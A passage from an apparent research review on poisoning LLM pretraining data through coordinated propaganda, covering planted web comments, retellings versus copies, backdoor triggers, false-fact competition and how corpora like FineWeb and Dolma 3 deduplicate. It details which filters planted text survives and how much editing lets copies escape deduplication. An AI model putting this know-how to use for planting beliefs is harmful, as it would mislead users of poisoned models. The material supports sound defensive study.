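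The gap between 9.7% and 96.6% is not a good estimate of what rewording does for a real campaign, because these models had trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one wording per person. Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about others whose biographies came in a single wording. The models seem to have learned a general way of retrieving facts that also worked for facts they had seen in only one form.

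Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested this idea directly. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented capital cities written only as statements, and another on the same capitals in five forms, including a question and a dialogue. They then trained both copies on new capitals written only as statements. Asked to complete a statement, both recalled almost all of the new capitals. Given a list entry of the form "- Capital of X:", a format neither had trained on, the first copy got 0% right and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new capitals left it at 0%.

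The earlier facts didn't have to be about the same subject, or even true. Earlier training on currencies gave an average of 94% across two unfamiliar forms of request, and training on wrong capitals gave 68%, compared with about 1% after statements alone. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with eight language models in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They had the models memorize pairs of names separated by a meaningless token, and the models could then use the pairs after a little fine-tuning on meaningful prompts. The researchers list repurposing memorized data for malicious ends among the risks.

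The open web contains questions, lists, dialogues and quizzes on all kinds of subjects. A model trained on it should therefore be much better than a biography-only model at using a claim that appears in its training data in only one wording. Exact copies of a propaganda article could well affect such a model's answers, so there is still reason to deduplicate them.

### Paraphrases and retellings

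Chang and colleagues found no lasting advantage for paraphrases, while Allen-Zhu and Li found a very large one. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to batch size, which was 96 sequences for Allen-Zhu and Li and 2,048 for Chang and colleagues. In a small batch, a repeated document makes up much of the text used for each update, and the model overfits to its wording. Paraphrasing the document prevents this, and so does a large batch, because the document is then a smaller share of the text. When Lee, Huang and colleagues tested batches of 64, a repeated document stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, while the paraphrased version kept helping until about 40. At a batch size of 256, the advantage of paraphrasing had mostly disappeared. Developers pretrain large models with large batches, so the large-batch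 results are more relevant here.

Lee, Huang and colleagues also went beyond paraphrase by having a language model retell each of 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical case reports as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with batches of 1,024, and the table shows the results. Every trained version received the same number of tokens about the documents.

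| Text added to training | Factual questions | Questions requiring inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

On the multiple-choice questions, paraphrases did no better than copies, but retellings did clearly better than both. The highest-scoring model never trained on the original documents. It was also the worst of the four trained versions at predicting the documents' own phrases in fill-in sentences, which test recall.

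The gains are modest in absolute terms and depend on scale. A 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the retellings, and the advantage grew with size up to 32 billion parameters, the largest model tested. Retellings that people had written and posted on the web showed the same pattern, though for only two documents. The quality of the generator hardly mattered. Lee, Huang and colleagues compared eleven generator set-ups, and models learned best from the retellings produced by the one with the least knowledge of the subject. A coordinated network would not need an expensive model to turn one set of talking points into an op-ed, an explainer and a question-and-answer page.

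These documents were accurate, and nothing in the rest of the training data contradicted them. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested something closer to a false claim, because most of their invented facts conflicted with what the model had already learned, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each fact, either as one sentence in two fixed formats or as 24 varied examples that included rewordings, questions and consequences.

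After training on the repeated sentence, the model's answers often included the fact but did not apply it. An answer about whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen, for example, might mention that the metal melts in the cold but not that the vessel would melt. Answers that at least included the fact were 26 to 28 percentage points more common than answers that had the right conclusion. The gap was 3 to 4 points with varied examples. It was 5.4 points in a control that used only varied questions asking for the fact, with no worked consequences, so most of the benefit came from the variety.

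O'Neill and colleagues then trained the model on twenty facts in a row. At the end, it answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if every fact had come as a repeated sentence, and 46% if every fact had come in varied examples. In a follow-up experiment, they separately varied the format of an early fact and of the ten facts after it, and only the later format made a clear difference. Accuracy on the early fact was 8% to 9% if the later facts were repetitive and 44% to 48% if they were varied, however the model had learned the early one. The gap seems to arise because repetitive training damages whatever the model learned before it, rather than because varied wording makes a claim last longer. They also trained on one example at a time, which is very different from pretraining.

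### Why a translation can act like a copy

These experiments all measured how well a model had learned a fact, whereas Kazdan and colleagues studied how training on a document changes the model's parameters. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which training on that text would push the model. If two texts' gradients point the same way, training on the second mostly repeats the effect of training on the first.

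The researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and made several altered versions of each. Some had 5% of their characters swapped or 5% of their words dropped, some had every other letter capitalized, and some were machine translations into Chinese, French or German. The researchers computed the gradient of every version in models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They then compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered versions with the similarity between those of unrelated English pages.

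In weak models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, and sometimes less. The gradients mostly reflected the language and the letter case. In more capable models, the translation's gradient was clearly closer to the original's. The same shift happened within a single training run. Early on, gradient similarity distinguished a page's altered versions from unrelated pages no better than chance, but it improved as training went on, sooner in larger models.

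Kazdan and colleagues explain this by dividing each gradient into a part common to all text, a part that depends on the document's meaning and a part that depends on its surface form. A model that can't yet handle French learns mostly about the language itself from any French page. Once it represents an English sentence and its French translation in much the same way, it learns mainly what the page is about, which is the same in both languages. They write ρ for the share of the gradient that comes from meaning, after removing the part common to all text. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the model's capability.

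They did not test paraphrases within one language, or two articles that make the same claim with different arguments. A translation preserves every detail of a text, so it is closer in meaning to the original than most pieces of coordinated content are to each other.

Texts with nearly the same meaning are also common after ordinary deduplication. Kazdan and colleagues converted all 192 million documents in an already deduplicated collection of educational web pages into embeddings. They drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. Neighbours get closer as a sample grows because the space fills up, and up to about a million documents they did so at a steady, predictable rate. Above ten million, they got closer much faster than that. In a collection of 44 million documents written by language models, this acceleration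 began at about a tenth of the sample size. Larger models are more sensitive to repeated meaning, and they also train on larger corpora, which contain more of it.

### How much a thousand rewordings count for

Kazdan and colleagues combine the two findings in a formula for the number of independent documents that a corpus is really worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1) / K_eff)

Here n is the number of documents and K_eff is the effective number of distinct meanings among them. The chance that two documents picked at random have the same meaning is 1/K_eff, so K_eff equals the number of distinct meanings if all are equally common and is smaller if a few dominate.

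The formula comes from averaging gradients. The gradients of unrelated documents point in all directions and partly cancel, so their average shrinks in a known way as documents are added. The gradients of documents with the same meaning don't cancel, so their average shrinks more slowly, and n_eff is the smaller number of unrelated documents that would shrink the average by the same amount.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and 100 equally common meanings. If ρ is 0, the model treats every document as new and n_eff is 1,000. If ρ is 0.1, n_eff is 1,000 / (1 + 0.1 × 999/100), or about 500. At 0.5 it is 167, and at 0.9 it is 100. So n_eff for the same corpus falls as the model gets better. Adding more rewordings can't raise n_eff above K_eff/ρ, which is 200 when ρ is 0.5.

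Redundant documents add little general knowledge, but they can still be harmful. If all 1,000 documents make one claim, K_eff is 1, and with ρ at 0.5 they add about as much general knowledge as two independent documents. They add so little because they all push the model the same way, which is also why they can do harm.

The same assumptions allow a rough estimate of that push. If the typical push from one document is 1 unit and ρ is again 0.5, a thousand unrelated documents largely cancel, leaving about 32 units in no particular direction. A thousand exact copies add up to about 707 units toward the meaning and another 707 toward the exact wording. A thousand rewordings also add up to about 707 units toward the meaning, but their different wordings largely cancel, leaving only about 22 units. On this estimate, rewording a message makes it no less persuasive and removes nearly all of the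 verbatim memorization.

Kazdan and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it oversimplifies training. It holds the model's parameters fixed, whereas in real training the push weakens as the model learns the claim and fades between exposures. It also assumes that every rewording has the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues' training experiments used exact repeats in models of up to 344 million parameters, and measured the loss on other text rather than the model's stance on any claim.

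### Which copies deduplication removes

These results suggest that exact and fuzzy deduplication may remove copies of a claim but keep the reworded versions, which teach it more effectively than the copies do. This is an inference, since none of these researchers deduplicated their invented facts and then questioned the model.

Retellings as blog posts or question-and-answer pages taught facts better than copies did, even with large batches, and they share too little wording for MinHash to match them. Plain paraphrases seem to teach only about as well as copies when batches are large, so it is an overstatement to say that copies teach least. Deduplication still has a problem, because it misses thorough rewordings, and each of them teaches the claim at least as well as a deleted copy would have. Most of these experiments concern facts that have a single right answer and that nothing in the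 training data contradicts. Opinions on disputed subjects could behave differently, and other researchers have tested those by planting them in web comments.

Semantic deduplication, which compares embeddings instead of wording, is the obvious remedy. Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language model research, describes SemHash, a program that processes 1.8 million short records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that semantic deduplication removed about 30% of the training data for NVIDIA's Cosmos, a model trained on video. In web text, Li and colleagues found clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages in which up to 99.96% were redundant.

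It is less clear whether semantic deduplication would catch a campaign's rewordings. A close paraphrase should have an embedding near the original's, but a blog post and a question-and-answer page made from the same talking points differ in structure, length and tone, so their similarity may well fall below the usual cut-off of 0.95. If so, semantic deduplication would tend to miss the versions from which a model learns the invented facts best. Translations are a problem too, because SemDeDup compares documents only within a cluster, and with an embedding model trained mainly on English, the Russian and English versions of an article will probably fall in different clusters.

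Loosening the threshold would catch more of these but also delete more pages that aren't duplicates. More than half of Li and colleagues' matches just above 0.95 were already wrong. They say their softer rule, which requires several matches, saved a substantial volume of valuable technical pages.

Semantic deduplication puts independent reporting at particular risk of deletion. If forty journalists go to a town and each write about the same massacre, their articles will have much the same meaning. A program that compares only meaning can't distinguish them from forty rewordings of a press release, although the forty reports are much better evidence. No study seems to have measured how many such reports semantic deduplication deletes.

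Even a perfect version of the method would remove evidence of independent agreement. Suppose a ministry publishes 1,000 reworded denials of the massacre, and 40 other documents report it. Reducing each side to one document makes the ratio 1 to 1, which is a clear improvement. But if 1,000 newspapers report the massacre independently and the ministry publishes a single denial, the same method also makes the ratio 1 to 1, and the model loses the evidence that almost everyone who looked into it agreed.

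## Opinions planted in web comments, traced through filtering and training

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated one party praising a company in comment sections across the web. ("Poisoning" means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour.) They estimated how much of the praise would reach a training corpus, then trained models on text of this kind and measured which company the models favoured. Deduplication removed none of the planted comments. The comments had a large effect on pretrained models, but post-training removed most of that effect in the larger ones.

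### How many comments reach the corpus

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found the ones with comment sections. They replaced existing comments in their own copies with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering steps used for Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
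|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together pass 5.5% of pages with planted comments. These steps assess the whole page, and the comment is a small part of it. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so most of the losses seem to come from the host pages rather than the planted text.

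The 0.13% is an upper bound because it assumes that someone comments on every page with a comment section. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 such pages and found that only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. Restricting the estimate to those pages would lower it to about 0.03%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 web corpus, which is 0.067% of documents. However, Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus, while the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the finished corpus. The altered pages' share of the finished corpus would therefore be higher than 0.13%. These results apply to one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

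Adverts did not work as a way to plant opinions, because Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and most adverts load only when the code runs. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots.

### Why deduplication made no difference

The document-level deduplication filter in Graf and colleagues' pipeline did not change how many comments survived. The filter compares whole pages, which differ even though the comments on them may be identical. Two 800-word pages that share only a 37-word comment have 33 five-word sequences in common out of about 1,560, a Jaccard similarity of 0.02. Each page would have to be only about 43 words long, including the comment, to reach 0.75, where MinHash typically starts to catch most pairs.

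The test was also too small to show the full effect of deduplication. By the figures above, only about 240 altered pages remained at the end of the pipeline, and small samples contain few repeats of any kind. In a full corpus, deduplication would at least remove repeat crawls of the same host page.

The researchers did not test removing repeated passages, a method that could in principle find a comment inside a page. Whether it would find one depends on the minimum length of the passages it removes. The average planted comment is about 225 bytes long, less than half the 500-byte minimum in *Olmo 3*. Lee and colleagues used a 50-token minimum, or about 37 words, and many of the comments would fall just above or just below it.

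Paragraph-level methods, such as the one Soldaini and colleagues used for Dolma, look more promising because a comment often forms its own paragraph after extraction. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a tool that removes duplicate documents and paragraphs in one pass. Nobody seems to have tested either method on planted comments.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase altered pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a weak defence against planted opinions. It could also make deduplication harder, because identical comments may come out in different words.

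### What the comments did to the models

For the training experiments, Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short exchanges for each of three pairs of companies, favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. The exchanges gave a range of reasons, such as comfort, safety or cost. For each pair, 40 exchanges went into the training data and 20 were for testing. The test compared the probabilities of two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A score of 50% means the model favours neither company.

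They trained models of five sizes from scratch, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without the planted text.

| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
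| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the largest base model favoured the planted company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. After post-training, the scores were 54.0% and 51.3%, a gap equivalent to one or two of the 60 test questions (20 for each of three pairs). Increasing the planted text a hundredfold also no longer changed the score much.

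Post-training may not have erased the preference. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same layout as its planted text but tested the post-trained models in a chat format. As with the invented facts, some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar format. The planted text's layout also seems to matter. At 1.3 billion parameters and the highest dose, text labelled as a question and answer still had an effect of 2.2 points after post-training, while text without labels had none (−0.3). The post-training was also light, consisting only of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example conversations.

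If the average page has 1,000 tokens, a 50-token comment on 0.13% of pages makes up 0.0065% of the text, so a realistic dose would be between the two lower ones. The 0.1% dose is much higher than the survival estimate supports, unless the altered pages make up a much larger share of the finished corpus.

Each dose also repeats the same forty exchanges many times. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at 50 tokens per exchange, the highest dose is about a million insertions, or 26,000 copies of each exchange. Even the lowest dose includes each one about 260 times. Removing short repeated passages would have reduced any of these doses to one copy of each exchange. Graf and colleagues did not try this, though it would have directly tested whether deduplication protects a model's opinions.

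### A broader test that includes false facts

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found more persistence. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. The planted text was conversations in which an assistant always favours one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other fifty were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

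Zhang and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. On questions held back from training, the models' answers still leaned towards the planted side more than clean models' answers did, for both products and facts. The paper gives the increases only in a bar chart whose scale stops at 25 percentage points, so they are hard to compare exactly with Graf and colleagues' results.

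The dose looks high because it seems to have covered all hundred comparisons at once. If so, each comparison had about 0.001% of the training tokens, the same as the lowest dose in the comment experiments, where little was left after post-training in the larger models. The results could differ because Zhang and colleagues used other post-training data and trained their larger models on less text for their size. They also tested a hundred comparisons rather than three, which makes their average more trustworthy. They saw no clear relationship between model size and the strength of the planted beliefs, so it remains uncertain whether larger models lose planted opinions more easily.

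Zhang and colleagues tested lower doses only for an attack that makes a model produce gibberish after a particular string of characters. The result people sometimes cite from this work, that 0.001% of the data is enough to change a model lastingly, is about that attack. Zhang and colleagues did not look for the smallest dose that changes a belief.

### When a false claim competes with a true one

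The factual comparisons competed with ordinary web text stating that Everest is taller, and Zhang and colleagues didn't control how much of that text there was. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) controlled the amount of competing text in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck. A set share of the statements gave a plausible wrong answer instead, in this case a ball. The statements came in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

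When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. At 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models were mostly switching from the true answer to the false one rather than becoming unsure. The switch often happened suddenly, after a long stretch of training with no visible effect. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones.

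These percentages are shares of the statements about those 52 facts, and the models trained on nothing else during this stage. The results therefore don't show what would happen if 10% of a web corpus were false. Long training on such narrow data also damaged the models, which began to give repetitive or broken explanations for their false answers. The balance between false and true statements on a subject had a large effect, even for facts the models already knew, and this finding does seem transferable.

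Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether models favor truth when true and false claims are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora, every wrong solution followed the same false rule, while in others each had its own random error.

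Comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer would be misleading here. Suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and random errors can take ten forms. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every possible wrong answer:

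share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong answer))

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters preferred the correct answer in 54.5% to 56.8% of comparisons when the errors were random, a modest advantage. They preferred it in 49.3% to 50.7% when the errors followed a single consistent false rule, which is no advantage. The models favored the false rule's answers when those were more common than the correct ones, preferring them in 72% of comparisons when they made up 60% of the data and in 90% when they made up 80%. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs with names replaced consistently (every "Paris" became "Tokyo"), and the models showed no preference for the true version.

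People who make independent mistakes tend to make different ones, and on these results that gives the truth a slight advantage. A coordinated narrative is consistent by design, so the truth would not have that advantage over it. The evidence comes mostly from arithmetic and algebra, where nothing marks one source as better than another, and one of the consistent rules still did slightly worse than the correct answers, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. The pattern still helps explain when deduplication could matter. Suppose 600 identical articles make a false claim and 400 separately written ones contradict it. Removing exact copies would cut the false side from 60% of the articles to one in 401. If the 600 articles were all worded differently, it would stay at 60%.

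The style of comments matters as well as their number. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave models conflicting information in different styles and found that the models learned faster from formal, well-spelled text and favoured its version of the facts. Larger models showed a stronger preference. The researchers attribute this to consistency, as models favour features associated with text that agrees with most of the data. A sloppy comment may therefore influence a model less than a news article that contradicts it, but a professionally written state media article would not have this disadvantage. Rewriting comments in the style of an encyclopedia could also remove it, though no one has measured this.

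The amount of competing text also varies by language. Graf and colleagues suggest that planted text could more easily saturate a language with little text on the web. Fewer articles would then contradict a campaign of a given size.

### Why 250 documents are not enough to change a belief

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. No model reliably produced gibberish after the trigger when trained with 100 of these documents, but every model learned to with 250, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

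The experiment doesn't show that 250 articles can change what any model believes, mainly because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs elsewhere in the corpus. The model therefore learns what should follow it almost entirely from the planted documents. Adding more clean text makes those documents a smaller fraction of the corpus but doesn't contradict them. With a disputed political claim, a larger corpus also brings in more articles that deny it, so an influence campaign might have to grow along with the corpus to keep the same balance.

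Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour a model could learn. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but poisoning 0.1% of the data was not enough, even before safety training. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether the effect survives realistic post-training. Anthropic, which ran that study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

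The documents were also much longer than comments, averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about as much text as 8,400 comments of 50 tokens. Graf and colleagues use the 250 to work out how many pages an attacker would have to reach. That calculation makes sense for a trigger but has no clear meaning for an opinion.

Still, the comment experiments hint that the number of planted texts could matter more than their percentage for some opinions too. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% dose and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens. Their opinions shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model trained on 11 times as much text in total. With ten times as many planted tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Other sizes match less closely, and the similarity disappears after post-training. The web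 probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroen and Renault, so these opinions may have had almost as little competing text as a trigger phrase. To find out whether the same holds for a disputed claim, researchers would have to vary the number of planted articles and the number of rebuttals separately, at several corpus sizes. No published experiment seems to have done this.

### Defences that look inside the page

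Because the planted text is a fragment of an otherwise normal page, Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from the main text. Developers could remove comments during extraction or apply a separate quality filter to them. They could also flag pages where only the comments have changed between successive snapshots, or give less weight to pages that anyone can post on. Website owners could help by moderating repetitive comments before a crawler saves them.

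Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures. The simplest, removing every comment, would have stopped all the planted text in their simulation. It would also remove much ordinary discussion, including comments in which readers correct false claims in the article.

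## How FineWeb, Olmo 3 and other open corpora count repeated pages

Document-level deduplication catches whole articles much more easily than comments, but developers of open corpora apply it very differently. If one story ran on 1,000 websites for several years, one corpus might keep about 400 copies and another about 8,000.

### The rules

FineWeb, Hugging Face's English corpus, uses MinHash with the 14-band setting described earlier. Penedo and colleagues ran it separately on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots and kept one randomly chosen document per cluster, so copies of a page from different snapshots can all survive. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used the same settings for text in other languages. Unlike FineWeb, it compared pages across all snapshots, one language at a time, as *CulturaX* (2023) had done.

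*DataComp-LM* presents a corpus called DCLM-Baseline, whose developers used a Bloom filter instead of MinHash. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a newer data pipeline with the same type of filter, explains that the program cuts each paragraph into short overlapping sequences and looks them up in a table of sequences it has already read. If more than 80% are in the table, it drops the paragraph. Otherwise it keeps the paragraph and adds its sequences to the table, so the first copy survives. The matching sequences can come from many documents, so a paragraph stitched together from several sources counts as a duplicate even if it closely resembles none of them. DCLM's developers split their 70 terabytes of text into 100 parts, or shards, and ran the filter on each one separately, so up to 100 copies of an article can survive.

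The TxT360 corpus supplied most of the training data for *K2-V2*. Its developers pooled 99 snapshots with curated sources such as Wikipedia and searched the combined data for near duplicates. Their method resembles the one in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), which treats documents as duplicates at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. From each cluster of duplicates, they kept a curated document if there was one and otherwise preferred the most recent.

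*Olmo 3* combines several deduplication methods for its corpus, Dolma 3. Removing exact copies within each snapshot cut the pool by 24%, and removing them across all snapshots cut a further 43% of the original pool, so most exact repeats were the same text in different snapshots. For near duplicates, the developers split the remaining documents into 32 shards, ran MinHash on each, and kept the most recently crawled document in each cluster. Up to 32 lightly edited copies of an article can survive this step, one per shard.

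The rules also differ in how much editing a copy needs to escape detection. Suppose a publisher changes one word in every p, evenly spaced, and the program compares sequences of n words. Then (p − n)/p of the sequences stay intact. The last column shows the amount of editing at which the resulting similarity equals each corpus's threshold and copies start to escape.

| Corpus | What counts as a duplicate | Where the program looks | Which copy it keeps | Copies start to escape at |
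|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Documents about 75% similar (5-word sequences) | Within each snapshot | A random one | 1 changed word in 35 |
| FineWeb2 | As in FineWeb | All snapshots, by language | One per cluster | 1 word in 35 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Text with over 80% of its 13-token sequences already read | Within each of 100 shards | The first it reads | 1 token in 65 |
| TxT360 | Documents about 80% similar (13-word sequences) | All snapshots and curated sources | Curated, then newest | 1 word in 117 |
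| Dolma 3 | Exact copies; documents about 80% similar (5-token sequences); repeated passages of 500 bytes | All snapshots for exact copies, 32 shards for near copies | The newest near copy | 1 token in 45 |

TxT360's developers search the most widely for duplicates, but their rule is the easiest to evade. Four or five well-spaced changes to a 500-word article are enough to bring its similarity to the original down to the threshold, compared with about 14 for FineWeb. Editors usually change only the headline and dateline, which breaks far fewer word sequences than evenly spread changes.

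Which copy the program keeps can affect what a model learns about a text's source. If a ministry's article appears on 600 sites and the program keeps one copy at random, the ministry's own page has a 1 in 600 chance of being kept. Keeping the newest copy replaces an uncorrected news story with its corrected version, but it can also replace the original with a late repost.

### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different snapshots

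Penedo and colleagues first tried to remove near duplicates across all 96 snapshots. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting whatever matched a page in a newer one. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text, and about 4 trillion tokens remained out of 36 trillion. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better on benchmarks than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb, the older corpus presented in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

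To find out why, they took one snapshot from 2013 and trained two models, one on the 31 billion tokens they had kept and one on 171 billion tokens of the text they had removed, which they first deduplicated within that snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. They found that the kept text had more adverts, more incoherent lists of keywords and worse formatting.

Global deduplication left a copy of each good page in a newer snapshot, but it gave junk pages that appeared only once a larger share of the training data. Say a useful reference page is in 50 snapshots, and a page of random keywords is in only one because the site generates new text for every visitor. Deduplicating within each snapshot keeps 50 copies of the useful page and one of the keyword page, while deduplicating across all snapshots keeps one of each.

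Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched the one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues then applied four lighter kinds of global removal to the result, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of every line, and all four lowered the scores. They hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, can do harm.

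The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the benchmarks tested common sense, science and general knowledge. The results give developers a good reason to keep repeat crawls of useful pages, but the benchmarks did not test whether doing so makes a model more or less likely to adopt a campaign's claims.

### Removing every copy, then choosing what to repeat

*K2-V2* takes the opposite approach, arguing that a developer should first remove duplicates everywhere, so that any repetition in training is "a design choice, not an accident". The number of times a page occurs in Common Crawl depends partly on things that have little to do with its value, such as how often the crawler visited it. After deduplication, the developer can decide how many times the model should train on each page.

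Having removed the copies, they put many of them back. They count how many duplicates each document had and repeat it accordingly:

| Duplicates found | Times the document counts in training |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| Up to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| Over 1,000 | 10 |

They chose these weights for web pages by judgement, with help from small experiments. A document from a curated source gets a weight of 2 if it appeared more than once. They use a few fixed levels instead of the exact count because they regard duplication as only an indirect sign of quality.

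A document's weight rises much more slowly than its number of copies, from 3 at 5 copies to only 10 at 5,000. Documents with more than 100 copies make up about 0.4% of the final training mix. But about two thirds of the web text in the mix, counting material generated from it, comes from pages that had at least one duplicate.

The generated material could also make a coordinated narrative easier for a model to learn. The developers used a quality filter to select roughly the best 22% of their web pages, had a small language model write questions and answers about each page, and appended them to the text. These expanded documents make up about 16% of the mix. In the experiments on new facts described earlier, models learned more from retellings, including questions and answers, than from copies. If a well-written propaganda article passed the quality filter, the pipeline would generate questions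 and answers about it too. The developers checked a sample of 8,000 documents, and on average over 95% of the pairs passed, but they tested whether the page supported the answer, not whether the answer was true.

The *Olmo 3* developers also removed copies first and repeated documents afterwards. They considered the number of copies a weak sign of quality and knowingly discarded it. Instead, they repeated documents up to seven times according to a quality classifier's score.

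Penedo and colleagues' failed global run doesn't necessarily count against either of these projects, because it removed copies without giving the surviving documents any extra weight. For *FineWeb2*, the same group recorded the size of every cluster of copies and used it to decide how often to repeat the surviving document, a step they call rehydration. They tested this with 1.46-billion-parameter models in nine languages. Global deduplication alone helped a lot in some languages and hardly at all in others, while rehydration generally improved the results further, even where deduplication had done little. This suggests that the earlier run failed because it lost the documents' relative proportions, rather than because it removed copies globally.

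### The number of copies as a sign of quality

Several experiments support the idea that copied pages are better than average, up to a point. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) used the many duplicates that remain in DCLM-Baseline. They cut the corpus from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25.

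| How they chose the sample | Average on 22 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from everything | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of pages with seven or more duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Training on whole groups of duplicates was clearly worst, since the model saw the same text over and over. The samples in the second and third rows both contain few repeats, because each is a small part of the corpus. But when sampling from everything, a page with 20 copies has 20 chances of getting in, so the sample favours widely copied pages, and the model trained on it did much better than the model trained on the other sample. The last row also suggests that favouring widely copied pages helps, since its rule discards over 96% of the documents and still does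 about as well as random sampling.

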